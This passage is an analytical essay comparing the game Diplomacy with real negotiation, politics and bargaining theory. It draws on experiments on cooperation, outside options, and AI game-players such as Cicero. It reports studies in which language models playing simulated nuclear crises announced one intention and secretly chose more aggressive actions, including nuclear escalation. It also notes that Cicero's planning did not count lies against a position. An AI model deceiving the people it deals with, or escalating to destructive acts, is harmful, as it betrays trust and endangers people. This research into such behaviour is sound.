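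Models also differ from each other. In the two-player games of *The Multi-Agent Minefield*, where each model played against itself, Claude 4.5 models reached the best joint outcome most often, while models from Google and DeepSeek did worse. In one-off games, players can't punish cheating later, so a model that defects in them might still cooperate in Welfare Diplomacy. Still, today's models may not be as trusting as GPT-4 was in 2023.

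## What is lost when the rules, players and moves never change?

Welfare Diplomacy changes what players are rewarded for, but it keeps the same board, orders and seven players. These stay fixed throughout a game, so players, unlike politicians, know from the start who can take part and what moves are possible.

Besides moving and supporting, a unit can only hold its position or, if it is a fleet at sea, carry an army across the water. Beaten units retreat or disband. Players add or remove units once a year, and there are no other moves. Each combination of orders has exactly one result. No eighth power can join, and none of the seven can split in two. A supply centre is worth the same in 1910 as in 1901, whereas a real province can become more valuable when somebody finds oil there. Everyone can see every unit. The whole ruleset is 24 pages long, according to Military Strategy Magazine.

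Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, replayed 33,279 online games through a program that applies the rules. The program reproduced every recorded board in 33,194 of them (99.7%). Players therefore have no uncertainty about how the game works, but they don't know what the others intend or have said to each other in private.

### Changing the rules to change the winner

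In politics, parties can bargain over the rules that decide who wins. Suppose one party has 40% of the vote in every district and two others have 30% each. If each district elects one member and the candidate with the most votes wins, the largest party takes every seat. Under proportional representation, it takes 40% of the seats, and the other two parties can govern together. Changing the system could put the largest party out of office without any voter changing their mind.

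Minority parties in Switzerland used this strategy. *Electoral reform* (Walter, 2019) describes two ways they brought in proportional representation. Sometimes opposition parties briefly held a majority in parliament and used it to pass the reform. Other times they put the reform to a popular vote, and if it passed, it became law without parliament being able to amend it. Either way, the dominant parties couldn't adjust the details to protect themselves.

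Boix (2014), in *Setting the Rules of the Game*, argues that ruling parties choose electoral systems to maximise their own representation. They keep a system while it benefits them and the electorate stays much the same, and reconsider it when new voters arrive or existing voters change their preferences.

In Diplomacy, if Russia reaches 17 centres, the other players can't vote to raise the winning total to 20. They have to stop Russia on the board. Riker's prediction about coalitions also assumes that the size of a winning majority is fixed, but real factions may find it easier to change that number than to recruit another partner.

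Politicians can also change who is playing. Four senior members of Britain's Labour Party left in 1981 to found a new party, and NATO admitted Finland in 2023. Politicians can invent moves too. When the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways to West Berlin in 1948, the United States and Britain supplied the city by air for nearly a year. A planner who considered only leaving, giving way or forcing a way through on the ground would have missed the airlift. Diplomacy players do invent agreements, such as demilitarised zones, but they never have to look for an order outside the rulebook.

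### Both sides can count the armies

Real governments often misjudge each other's strength, which can prevent a settlement. Fearon's example assumed that both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.6, so both would prefer any settlement giving A between 0.5 and 0.7 to a war costing each of them 0.1. If A believes its chance is 0.85, it will refuse anything below 0.75. B still puts A's chance at 0.6 and will concede no more than 0.7. They fight, although a settlement would have left both better off. In general, the bargaining range disappears when A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of that chance by more than the combined cost of war, here 0.2.

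A secret weapon or an untested army can make rivals disagree about how a war would turn out. Diplomacy has neither, and Austria and Turkey can count the same units on the board. Their estimates of a war's outcome may still differ widely because they disagree about whether Russia will join in. But predicting what other players will do is a different skill from judging a rival's strength from partial evidence, and a player who is good at the first hasn't shown that they can do the second.

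### Getting a deal accepted at home

A Diplomacy player can accept an offer and carry it out without asking anyone, which a government usually can't do. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with each other and must also get the result accepted at home. He called this acceptance "ratification". It may be a formal vote or something less formal, such as trade unions going along with an austerity programme their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund. Each side's "win-set" is the set of deals its own people would ratify.

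Suppose a deal is a number from 0 to 10. A wants it high and B wants it low. A's ratifiers will accept 4 or more and B's will accept 7 or less, so the leaders can agree on anything from 4 to 7. If A's ratifiers later insist on at least 6, only deals from 6 to 7 remain.

The stricter ratifiers help A's negotiator by raising the worst deal A could get from 4 to 6. American negotiators used this advantage in the Panama Canal talks, when the Secretary of State repeatedly warned Panama that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But if A's ratifiers insist on 8, no deal is possible. Before the Falklands War, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements that one government or the other rejected for domestic reasons. Putnam thinks war became almost inevitable once it was clear that the two sides' win-sets didn't overlap.

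Ratification also makes broken promises harder to interpret. Japan's prime minister Eisaku Sato made President Nixon a promise about textiles that he couldn't keep. Putnam calls this "involuntary defection", rather than deliberate cheating, and notes that a negotiator may try to pass off one as the other. In Diplomacy, if Austria fails to send Turkey the support it promised, Turkey may suspect a lie, a change of mind or a badly written order, but it knows that nobody overruled Austria.

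Divisions at home can also make a deal possible. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan promised faster growth and the United States promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices. Putnam suggests that a faction in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but was too weak to get it adopted alone. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder about its oil imports. Nearly all the promises were kept, though Putnam admits that it is difficult to prove what would have happened without the summit.

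In Putnam's model, a skilled negotiator may look for allies inside the other side's government, or use foreign pressure to win an argument in their own. The model also applies to party leaders in a coalition and to unions bargaining with employers. Diplomacy can't test any of this when a single player controls each power.

### Mattlin's classroom version

Teachers can add some of what is missing. Mattlin (2018), in *Adapting the DIPLOMACY board game concept for 21st century International Relations teaching*, reports on three university courses he taught between 2015 and 2017. He thought the original game taught students an extreme form of realism, the theory that states compete for power and can rely only on themselves. He wanted them to experience that logic and then see that other rules could produce a different logic.

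Citing Putnam, Mattlin had students play each power in pairs, so that they had to agree with a partner as well as with their rivals. He also added a team of peace mediators with no country of their own. In the first course he gave this job to the first team to be eliminated, but its members found it hard to stop being players and the other teams didn't see them as neutral. In the next two courses he appointed mediators from the start.

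The mediators needed something to offer, so he changed how the game could end. The surviving teams could sign an agreement ranking themselves from first to last, then withdraw units and hand over territory until the board matched it. A team could therefore finish first without betraying anyone. After the game, the class discussed whether international relations have to be based on enmity or could be based on rivalry or friendship.

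Both games with appointed mediators ended in an agreement. In 2016 the mediators' first attempt failed, but their second succeeded with a detailed plan and a sequence of talks. Russia hesitated because it seemed about to move from second place to first. In 2017 Italy demanded territory in exchange for signing, another team refused, and Italy signed anyway.

Two games are too few to show that the new rules caused the peace. Mattlin says the students were tired of fighting by then, and each course allowed at most ten hours of play. A pair of students also has much less internal politics than a government, since neither answers to voters.

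His students still couldn't change the rules during play. One losing team came close to trying when it declared itself neutral and asked the others to respect this. The rules didn't protect neutral teams, the others could see that the team was only trying to survive, and the attempt failed badly.

### Why fixed rules suit a machine

A program can use the rules of Diplomacy as an exact simulator that calculates the next board from the current one and everyone's orders. A program playing Turkey, for example, can compare the board that results if Austria supports an attack on Rumania with the one that results if Austria moves into Bulgaria instead. It still has to estimate how likely Austria is to do each, but it doesn't have to guess what board a given set of orders would produce.

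Cicero relied on the game's fixed rules, players and moves in both training and play. During self-play, it computed probabilities for the orders of all seven powers, drew one set of orders, and generated the next board from them. It then adjusted its estimates of how good each position was and repeated the process from the new board. Self-play needed no human opponents, so Cicero could learn from far more games than it could have played against people.

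Even so, the simulator covered only the orders. Bakhtin and colleagues left out conversations because they found that simulating them during this training would take an extremely large amount of computation. They relied instead on records of human games, in which conversation had already influenced the orders people chose.

Real-world negotiators have no such simulator. Nobody has a program that can compute how two parliaments will respond to a draft treaty, and a government can't replay a summit thousands of times to find out which opening offer works best. Some of what it learned from earlier negotiations may also stop being true if the rules or the parties change.

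A planner doesn't need an exact simulator. It can use a model that has learned from experience to predict what is likely to happen next, if the model is accurate enough.

### Language models as simulators

Ni and colleagues asked whether language models could predict events that depend on several people's decisions. They used human games of no-press Diplomacy and trades from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. For both, they compared predictions based on everyone's actions with predictions based on only one participant's.

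In the Diplomacy task, a model read a description of the current board and a set of orders, then wrote the next board. The answer counted as correct only if every unit and supply centre was right. Two GPT-6 models worked from instructions alone. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models on recorded games. The table gives the percentage of boards each model predicted correctly.

| Model | Given all players' orders | Given one player's orders |
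|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 29.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on 20,000 examples | 65.1 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on 320,000 examples | 93.8 | 24.4 |

With enough examples, the Qwen3 model learned the rules well enough to predict most boards from a full set of orders, but the extra training barely helped when the other players' orders were missing. The gap was widest on the turns when units move and fight. On those turns, the best-trained model got 87.7% of boards right with all the orders and 1.9% with only one player's orders.

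The GPT-6 scores probably understate what those models can do, because the models ran at low reasoning effort and, like the Qwen3 models, received neither the map nor a list of legal orders. It is also hard to get a whole board right. Someone with an independent 90% chance of guessing each of 20 orders correctly would get them all right only 12% of the time. DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, guessed 46% of the other players' orders correctly but almost never got a whole board right on these turns.

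The researchers repeated the test on games with messages to see whether conversation helps predict what the other players will do. Showing a small Qwen3 model the messages that one player had sent and received left its score almost unchanged, at 18.2% compared with 18.3%. In 44% of cases there were no messages to show, and a better model might have made better use of the messages in the other cases.

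These errors matter when a program plans. In another experiment, DipNet played one power for ten phases (rounds of orders) and succeeded if it finished with at least as many centres as it started with. It succeeded in 65% of games under the real rules. When a Qwen3 model simulated the rules and the other players' moves, the same program appeared to succeed 83% of the time. The researchers then replayed its orders from the simulated games against real DipNet opponents, and those orders succeeded only about 41% of the time. Part of that drop may have come from replaying fixed orders, which couldn't adapt to the real board. But the difference between 65% and 83% didn't involve replayed orders, and it suggests that the simulated opponents were too easy to beat.

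Imagined games were still useful for training. Ni and colleagues trained a player on 1,000 successful real games, and it met the same target 47.5% of the time. Adding 1,000 imagined games raised this to 53.5%, nearly as much as adding 1,000 more real ones (54%). An imperfect simulator can therefore replace some real experience, although this one had learned from 320,000 examples of real play.

The Polymarket results give some idea of how well models predict outcomes that no rulebook determines. The models predicted whether a price would rise, fall or stay the same over the next hour. The best-trained Qwen3 model was right 65.2% of the time when it saw only one trader's orders, and 72.5% when it saw everyone's. These scores aren't directly comparable with the Diplomacy ones. Knowing every order isn't enough to predict the price reliably, because the same trade can move it by different amounts,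 depending on offers that the records don't show and on how traders react to news. A negotiator usually has even less information, because nobody keeps a complete record of what the parties did, and there may be no agreed list of who they are.

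## What does a known last turn do to an alliance?

The organiser decides whether a game of Diplomacy has a last turn. The 2008 rulebook sets none, but Cicero's league and Duffy and colleagues' benchmark both had one. The choice matters because allies often keep their promises expecting to need each other again. Game theorists call the effect of expected future dealings on a present decision the "shadow of the future".

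### When a stab costs more than it gains

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, then score as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting scores higher whatever the partner does. Two players who meet only once and care only about points will therefore both defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

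Now suppose that after every round there is a probability δ that they will play another. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects forever. Someone who defects against such a partner gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so defecting doesn't pay if

2 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2

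This is true when the probability δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the score for defecting against a cooperator, R is the score when both cooperate and P is the score when both defect. Here the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Cooperation is then possible but not guaranteed, because a player who expects the other to defect every time still does best by defecting too.

Alliances in Diplomacy are probably harder to sustain than this, because a stab weakens the victim. Suppose Austria attacks Turkey and takes enough centres that Turkey can no longer punish it fully, and Austria gets 2 points in each later round instead of 1. The required probability rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or about 0.67. If Austria gets 3 points in each later round, Turkey can't deter it. The other players might still punish Austria by refusing to trust it or by attacking it.

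### How a last round undoes cooperation

Suppose instead that both players know they will play exactly ten rounds. In round 10 nobody can punish a defection later, so both defect. In round 9 both know this will happen whatever they do, so they gain nothing later by cooperating, and they defect then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, leads them to defect in every earlier round.

The argument holds for any known number of rounds. With these scores, players can sustain cooperation in a game that lasts two rounds on average if nobody knows which round will be the last, but not in a game of exactly a hundred rounds.

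But this reasoning holds only if each player is sure that the other will follow it all the way back. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that cooperation can survive among rational players who have some doubt about each other. If Austria thinks Turkey might be someone who always returns cooperation, it may be worth cooperating to find out. A Turkey that cares only about points then has a reason to act like such a person, because its first defection would reveal its motives and end a useful alliance. Both can therefore cooperate until only a few rounds remain.

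The doubt needn't be large. Suppose a player in an eight-round game must choose between defecting throughout and cooperating until the partner defects. If the partner is a conditional cooperator, these earn 12 and 24 points. If the partner always defects, they earn 8 and 7. Cooperating is the better bet as long as there is more than a 1 in 13 chance that the partner is a conditional cooperator. In a four-round game, that chance has to be more than 1 in 5. (Cooperating for seven rounds and defecting in the eighth would do better still against a conditional cooperator, which is why cooperation tends to fail at the end.)

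### What people do when they know the end

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested whether a known end matters, using 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half the sessions, someone rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. In the other half, the students knew the exact number of rounds. A three-in-four chance of continuing gives four rounds on average, so Dal Bó could compare those games with games of exactly four rounds. No two students met in more than one game. The table shows how often they cooperated, leaving out the first three games, when they were still learning.

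| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-in-four chance of another round | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |

Students who knew the fourth round was the last cooperated in it about as rarely as students who played only one round. They also cooperated less in the first round than students who didn't know when the game would end, even though both groups could expect the same number of rounds on average.

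Dal Bó also varied the payoffs. By the formula above, one set required a continuation probability of at least 0.54 and the other at least 0.45. When the actual probability was 0.5, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first set and 19% under the second. The difference is large for a fairly small change in payoffs, and it is in the direction the theory predicts.

But meeting the condition did not make cooperation common. Even with a three-in-four chance of another round, both players cooperated only 21% to 26% of the time. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, later gave people much more practice, with 23 to 77 repeated games each. Cooperation fell to low levels where it was impossible to sustain in theory, and often failed to develop even where it was possible.

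Experience can also make people better at exploiting a known end. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) had students at New York University play 20 or 30 repeated games, with partners randomly reassigned between games. Each game lasted exactly four or eight rounds, and the payoffs made cooperation either fairly safe or quite risky.

In the eight-round games with the safer payoffs, cooperation rose to nearly 90% in the first round but dwindled in the last. Students learned to cooperate up to a certain round and defect after that. Someone who expects a partner to defect in round 7 does best by defecting in round 6, and the partner can learn to do the same. Among pairs that got past the first round, the most common round for the first defection moved about one round earlier for every ten games they played. The students moved towards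 the result of backward induction through practice, even if few of them had worked it out beforehand.

This happened slowly. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices and used it to simulate many more games. With long games and safe payoffs, some cooperation remained in the early rounds after 1,000 games. In the other three conditions, it soon fell below 10%. Removing the most cooperative students from the simulation had only a limited effect, which suggests that the kind of partner Kreps and colleagues described explains some of the cooperation but not most of it.

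The subjects in these experiments were students who played for modest sums, had two choices and could not talk to each other. Diplomacy players can talk, and they have more than one possible ally. Still, the experiments suggest that a published end date is more likely to make players break alliances near the end than to stop them from forming any. Regular players may learn to break them earlier.

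### A league that stops in 1908

Bakhtin and colleagues confirm in their supplement that Cicero's games ended at the end of 1908. Since the game starts in spring 1901, players had at most sixteen turns to negotiate and move. Games that nobody had won by then were scored by squared centre counts.

Suppose four players are left in fall 1908, and Austria and Turkey have been allies all game. Austria can leave the board as it is or take two poorly defended Turkish centres.

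| | Austria | Turkey | England | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centres before the turn | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Share if Austria keeps the peace | 33% | 33% | 21% | 12% |
| Centres if Austria attacks Turkey | 12 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Share if Austria attacks Turkey | 47% | 21% | 21% | 12% |

The stab raises Austria's share by more than 13 percentage points, and Turkey has no turn left to respond. If the four players had instead agreed to a draw under the standard rules, each would have received 25% whether Austria held 10 centres or 12. A late stab would then be worthwhile only if it eliminated someone or won the game outright.

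Squaring centre counts also gives larger players more reason to attack. Austria would gain about 6.7 points by taking one centre from Turkey, while France would gain about 4.4 by taking one from England. Two allies who have both grown large therefore have the most to gain from attacking each other.

Turkey can do this arithmetic too. It may keep its units at home in fall 1908 instead of sending them to help Austria, and Austria may then decide to attack sooner. But if Austria attacks in the spring, Turkey has another set of orders to save its centres, because they change ownership only after the fall turn.

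Cooperation unravels less neatly in Diplomacy than in the prisoner's dilemma. Austria can attack on the last turn only if it has units close to weakly held Turkish centres. If its armies are on the other side of the map, it may have little better to do than keep helping Turkey. Even then, helping Turkey take one of England's centres lowers Austria's own share from 33.3% to 32.7%.

Games without an end date can also have a last turn. A player with 16 centres who can take two from an ally wins immediately, before anyone can retaliate. But only a player close to winning can do this, and the others can see the danger growing on the board. In a league with a set last year, even a stab that captures one centre can be worthwhile, and everyone knows from the start when it will be safest.

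This argument rests on the scoring rule, so it doesn't show how often players in Cicero's league acted on the incentive. An organiser could reduce the incentive by rolling a die, as Dal Bó did, each winter from 1907 onwards to decide whether the game continues. Games would still end within a reasonable time, but no player could be sure that a given turn was the last.

### Cicero planned its conversations one turn at a time

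A player can also undervalue the future when the end of the game is years away. Cicero's planner chose the intent behind each message (the moves planned for itself and the recipient) only for the current turn. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that if the intent also covered later turns, a model that imitated human players supplied those moves. If Cicero, playing Turkey, asked Austria for support into Rumania and offered help against Italy the following year, it would have planned the request, but the offer would have come from a prediction of what people usually do.

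Cicero did look further ahead on the board, but the position values it had learned in self-play ignored conversation, so a position scored no lower if Cicero had lied to reach it. The model that predicted the other players' moves took earlier messages into account, so its predictions could reflect Austria's distrust on later turns, but only after Cicero had broken its promise.

In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, Cicero could calculate the immediate gain from a stab but only part of the later loss. But its planner also penalised moves that strayed from human behaviour, which made it somewhat more likely to keep its word. Human players often keep promises because they care about next year, so a program that imitates them will keep some promises too, even without calculating what next year is worth.

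This shortcut probably hurt Cicero less in a league with short games than it would in a long relationship. A government may deal with the same neighbour for decades, and a lie that wins it a small concession can make every later negotiation harder. Cicero's score is good evidence that it could find partners for the current turn, but weaker evidence that it could judge when a partner's trust was worth more than an immediate gain.

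### The same model with and without a deadline

General-purpose language models can also behave differently when they face a deadline. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated two-player crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Nine games had no stated deadline, although the software stopped them after 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline written into the scenario.

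On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each a number, up to 1,000 for all-out war, but the models saw only descriptions in words. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. The table shows wins and losses, excluding games that models played against themselves.

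| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did, and its opponents learned they could safely push it back. Its escalation peaked at a median of 175, around the level of nuclear posturing. With a deadline, the median peak was 900, above the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack.

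In one twelve-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude thought this might mean GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 acted much less aggressively on turn 18 than it had said it would, then ordered a wide campaign of tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19. One of the simulation's random accidents turned that order into all-out war.

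Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's training made it reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. He admits he can't prove this from outside OpenAI. He also can't isolate the effect of the deadline, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the games without them. A model may fight harder in a scenario about its regime's survival than in one about an alliance, with or without a deadline.

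GPT-5.2 also faced different opponents in the two kinds of game. It played Claude, the strongest player without a deadline, in three of its four open-ended games, and Gemini in five of its eight deadline games. The difference in opponents can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games against Claude and won all three deadline games against it, though three games of each kind is very few.

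If GPT-5.2's six wins and six losses were shuffled at random among its twelve games, all four open-ended games would be losses about 3% of the time. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this rough check can't separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. It also doesn't account for the fact that any of the three models could have shown a striking pattern by chance. Payne says that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in all his findings.

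The simulation also isn't a direct test of alliances. Its two sides were enemies from the start, and one side's gain was the other's loss. GPT-5.2 seems to have escalated to avoid defeat before time ran out, whereas Austria stabs Turkey in 1908 because Turkey will have little time to retaliate. Half of the games with a deadline ended more than two turns before it, so a last-minute gamble can't explain all the results.

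Payne's games give a good reason not to judge a model's restraint by how it plays under a single time limit. Diplomacy would allow a cleaner test than his scenarios did. Researchers could start the same models from the same board many times, tell them in half the games that 1908 is the last year, and compare how often they attack their allies in each year up to then.

### Endings that bind only some of the parties

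Dal Bó observes that people's dealings with each other very rarely have a well-defined last stage that everyone knows about. Politics has many fixed dates, but most of them end the interaction for only some of the people involved.

A US president in a second term can't win another one, so the threat of losing the next election has little force. But the president's party still hopes to hold the office, and many members of Congress will run again. They may suffer if the president breaks a promise, so they have a reason to prevent it. A foreign government also has to consider whether the next president will honour a deal, a problem that Diplomacy players don't face.

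Elections give coalition partners something closer to a last turn. The British coalition formed in 2010 passed a law that set the next election for May 2015, so both parties knew years ahead when they would compete for votes again. The Conservatives took many of the Liberal Democrats' seats in that election and then governed alone. But before the election, neither party could be sure that it wouldn't need the other again. With the scores used above, a party that saw a 60% chance of needing its partner again would still have had reason to cooperate, as long as the partner would remember a betrayal.

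Treaties can expire on a known date too. In 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START, their treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, until February 2026. But a government that cheated in the last month would still have faced the other side, and its missiles, the month after. A treaty's expiry is more like the end of a one-year pact between Austria and Turkey in 1904 than the end of the game in 1908.

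In a coalition, sometimes only one partner knows that the relationship will soon end. A minister who has privately decided to resign can make promises that a colleague will have to keep, and partners who expect to deal with them for years may trust the minister too much. In a Diplomacy league where all seven players stop on the same published date, nobody has to work out who will leave sooner than expected.

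## What changes when a player can walk away?

A minister who resigns from a coalition can join another party or take a job outside politics. A Diplomacy player has nowhere else to go, and their units and supply centers have no value outside the game. They can't bring in an outside ally either. They can declare themselves neutral, but the rules don't protect neutral players, as the losing team in Mattlin's course learned.

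The game has two rough substitutes for leaving. The survivors can agree to a draw, but the agreement must be unanimous, so no player can fall back on that option without the others. A player can also drop one ally for another. Knowing how an alternative affects a negotiation helps in judging how close this comes to walking away.

### Being able to wait and being able to leave

Suppose A and B can share 10 if they reach a deal and get nothing otherwise. They would each get 5. If A can instead get 3 without a deal, how much this helps A depends on whether A receives the 3 while the talks are stuck or only by abandoning them.

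Workers on strike can have two kinds of alternative to a deal. One is the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. It includes strike pay, which supports the workers for as long as there is no deal. The other is an outside option, which is what a party can get by leaving the negotiation for something else. One example is a job at another firm, which pays the workers only once they have left.

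The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers will choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point, which is what each gets if they fail to agree. Suppose A and B are dividing a total of 10, and A's disagreement point is 3 while B's is 0. They maximise (x − 3)(10 − x), where x is A's share, so A gets 6.5. This is equivalent to giving A 3 and splitting the remaining 7 equally.

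Economists often treat outside options as disagreement points in the same formula. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compares this approach with an analysis of how strategic bargainers would behave, and the two give different answers.

| A's alternative | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Receives 3 while there is no deal | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Can leave for 3 | 5 | 5 |
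| Can leave for 7 | 7 | 3 |

The reasoning depends on A and B taking turns making offers and both losing a little from delay. Suppose the 10 loses a tenth of its value each round. With no outside options, whoever makes the first offer keeps 5.26 and offers the other 4.74. The other accepts, because refusing would mean waiting a round to claim 5.26, which would then be worth only 4.74. As the loss per round shrinks, both shares approach 5.

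If A can leave and get 3 whenever it refuses an offer, B can ignore the threat, because A can get more by staying. If A can get 7 by leaving, it will go unless B offers at least 7. B has no reason to offer much more, because A can't do better elsewhere.

Income during a deadlock works differently because A doesn't have to carry out any threat. A loses less than B from each round of delay, so it can hold out for more. The distinction also holds only if talks can continue after a refused offer. If one refusal ended them for good, A's alternative would be its disagreement point, and an alternative worth 3 would again get it 6.5.

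Watson's *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* credits Binmore and colleagues with the general rule, called the outside-option principle. A party's option to walk away changes nothing if it is worth no more than the party would have got without it. If it is worth more, the party gets the value of the option and the other side gets the rest.

Binmore and colleagues tested their prediction in a laboratory experiment, where it performed well compared with the conventional one. But people don't follow the theory exactly. Some participants in experiments of this kind turn down an offer and then propose something worse for themselves. In other bargaining experiments, some people have accepted an equal split that paid them less than they would have received with no deal.

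### Staying neutral and leaving treaties

Sweden stayed out of both world wars. Belgium was also neutral in 1914, but Germany invaded it. Neutrality is a useful outside option only for a country that others will leave alone, either because it is out of the way or because an attacker would lose a lot. A Diplomacy player can sometimes get one neighbour to leave them alone, but the others can still get closer to winning by capturing that player's supply centres.

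Governments can also leave treaties. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences, let either side withdraw on six months' notice. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and, once the six months had passed, was free to build defences that the treaty banned. It still had to deal with Russia, however, and the two governments signed a new treaty on nuclear weapons in May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect.

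War can be either a disagreement point or an outside option. In Fearon's example, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B after its costs. If failed talks lead straight to war, these values are the disagreement point, and Nash's solution gives A 0.6. If the two sides can keep talking, and neither gets anything from the disputed territory in the meantime, war is an outside option. An equal split then gives A 0.5, as much as it could expect from fighting, so threatening war doesn't increase A's share.

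### Rival bidders and no deal

A seller can look for a second buyer. In December 2017 Disney agreed to buy most of 21st Century Fox for about $52 billion. Comcast offered $65 billion the following June, Disney raised its own offer to about $71 billion, and Comcast gave up. Fox's shareholders gained a great deal from Comcast's bid without selling to Comcast. In the simple model, Disney only needed to match the rival offer. It paid more, perhaps because Comcast could have bid again.

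A buyer can also decide that no deal is best. In 2008 Microsoft raised its offer for Yahoo to $33 a share, Yahoo's board wanted $37, and Microsoft walked away. By November Yahoo's shares were trading at less than half of Microsoft's offer, although the financial crisis had hurt most other companies too.

An outside option can even harm the firm that has it. Watson imagines an inventor whose product would earn a manufacturer 10, and an existing contract that lets the manufacturer launch the product at any time by paying the inventor 9. The manufacturer might hope to delay the launch and bargain the payment down to 5, as it could without the contract. But if the inventor expects the manufacturer to launch as soon as an offer fails, the inventor will refuse anything below 9. The manufacturer then has no better deal to wait for, so it launches and keeps 1.

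Bargaining the payment down to 5 is also an equilibrium in Watson's model, so the outcome depends on what each side expects. The outside-option principle fails here because leaving gives the other side almost everything there is to share. Binmore and colleagues had studied a setting where both sides could leave.

### Staying out of government

In coalition talks, the disagreement point often favours the parties already in office. After Belgium's election in June 2010, the outgoing ministers stayed on as caretakers until December 2011 while the parties argued over a new government. A party's outside options include going into opposition and supporting a government in parliament without joining it.

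In 2017 Northern Ireland's Democratic Unionist Party agreed to support a Conservative minority government in key votes, without taking any ministries, in return for £1 billion of extra spending in the region. Arrangements like this don't fit Riker's prediction that parties will form a coalition just big enough to win, because the governing parties don't have a majority of their own.

Kaare Strøm's *Party Goals and Government Performance in Parliamentary Democracies* used data on 323 postwar governments to test whether minority governments are a rational choice or, as many had assumed, a poor substitute for a majority. His wider research supports the first view. He found that minority governments often perform as well as majority coalitions, and are especially likely when the opposition can influence legislation and parties expect a competitive election. Under those conditions, a party that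 stays out of government can get some of its policies passed without taking the blame for the government's record. The government may benefit too, because on each bill it can look for the partner that demands the fewest concessions.

Strøm reports in *Minority Government Revisited* that minority governments are no less common than they were a few decades ago. Norway has had only one long-term majority government in 50 years, which lasted from 2005 to 2013, according to Science Norway's article *Norway's very special rule for election to parliament*. But OxPol, a politics blog at Oxford University, reports that minority governments that lack a written agreement with the parties supporting them from outside are more likely than majority governments to end early.

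A small Diplomacy power can also help a larger one without a lasting alliance. But unlike a political party, it can't sit out a few years in safety and come back stronger after the next election.

### Is changing partners already an outside option?

Austria can leave Turkey for Russia, so Diplomacy players may seem to have outside options after all. In the invented war described earlier, Austria could expect 12% of the prize and Turkey 10% if they fought, or 30% between them if they kept the peace. If they go to war when they don't agree, war is their disagreement point, and Nash's solution gives Austria 16% and Turkey 14%.

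Suppose Russia offers Austria an alliance. Turkey can ignore the offer if it is worth 15% to Austria, but if it is worth 18%, Turkey has to let Austria have 18% and keep only 12% for itself, which is still better than fighting. The game therefore reproduces competition between possible partners, and a player who does well by playing two neighbours off against each other is using a skill that Fox's owners also needed.

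But Austria's alternative depends on bargains that the other players haven't yet made. What Russia will offer depends on what it could get from Turkey, and what Turkey would offer Russia depends on what Turkey could get from Austria. Binmore studied a simple version of this problem in *Bargaining and coalitions*. Each pair among three players controls a different cake, and only one cake can be divided. If every cake is worth 10 and everyone expects an even split, each player can turn down one partner and expect 5 from the other. Nobody can then demand more than 5, but this doesn't settle which two will make the deal and leave the third with nothing.

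*Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options* (Talamàs, 2019) resolves this circularity for some markets. When the obstacles to bargaining are small, its model always gives a single prediction of which coalitions form and how they share their gains. But the model applies to markets where conditions stay the same over time, and the position in Diplomacy changes every turn.

A new partner also doesn't get Austria out of the conflict. Russia may break its promise, and Turkey, now an enemy, is still next door. If the other six players all want Austria's centres, Austria has no alternative. Fox, by contrast, could have rejected both bidders and kept its business.

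### Judging that no deal is best

Diplomacy can test whether a player refuses a bad offer from a particular ally, but not whether the player recognises that every available deal is worse than leaving, because players can't leave. Other tests of language models include the option to leave.

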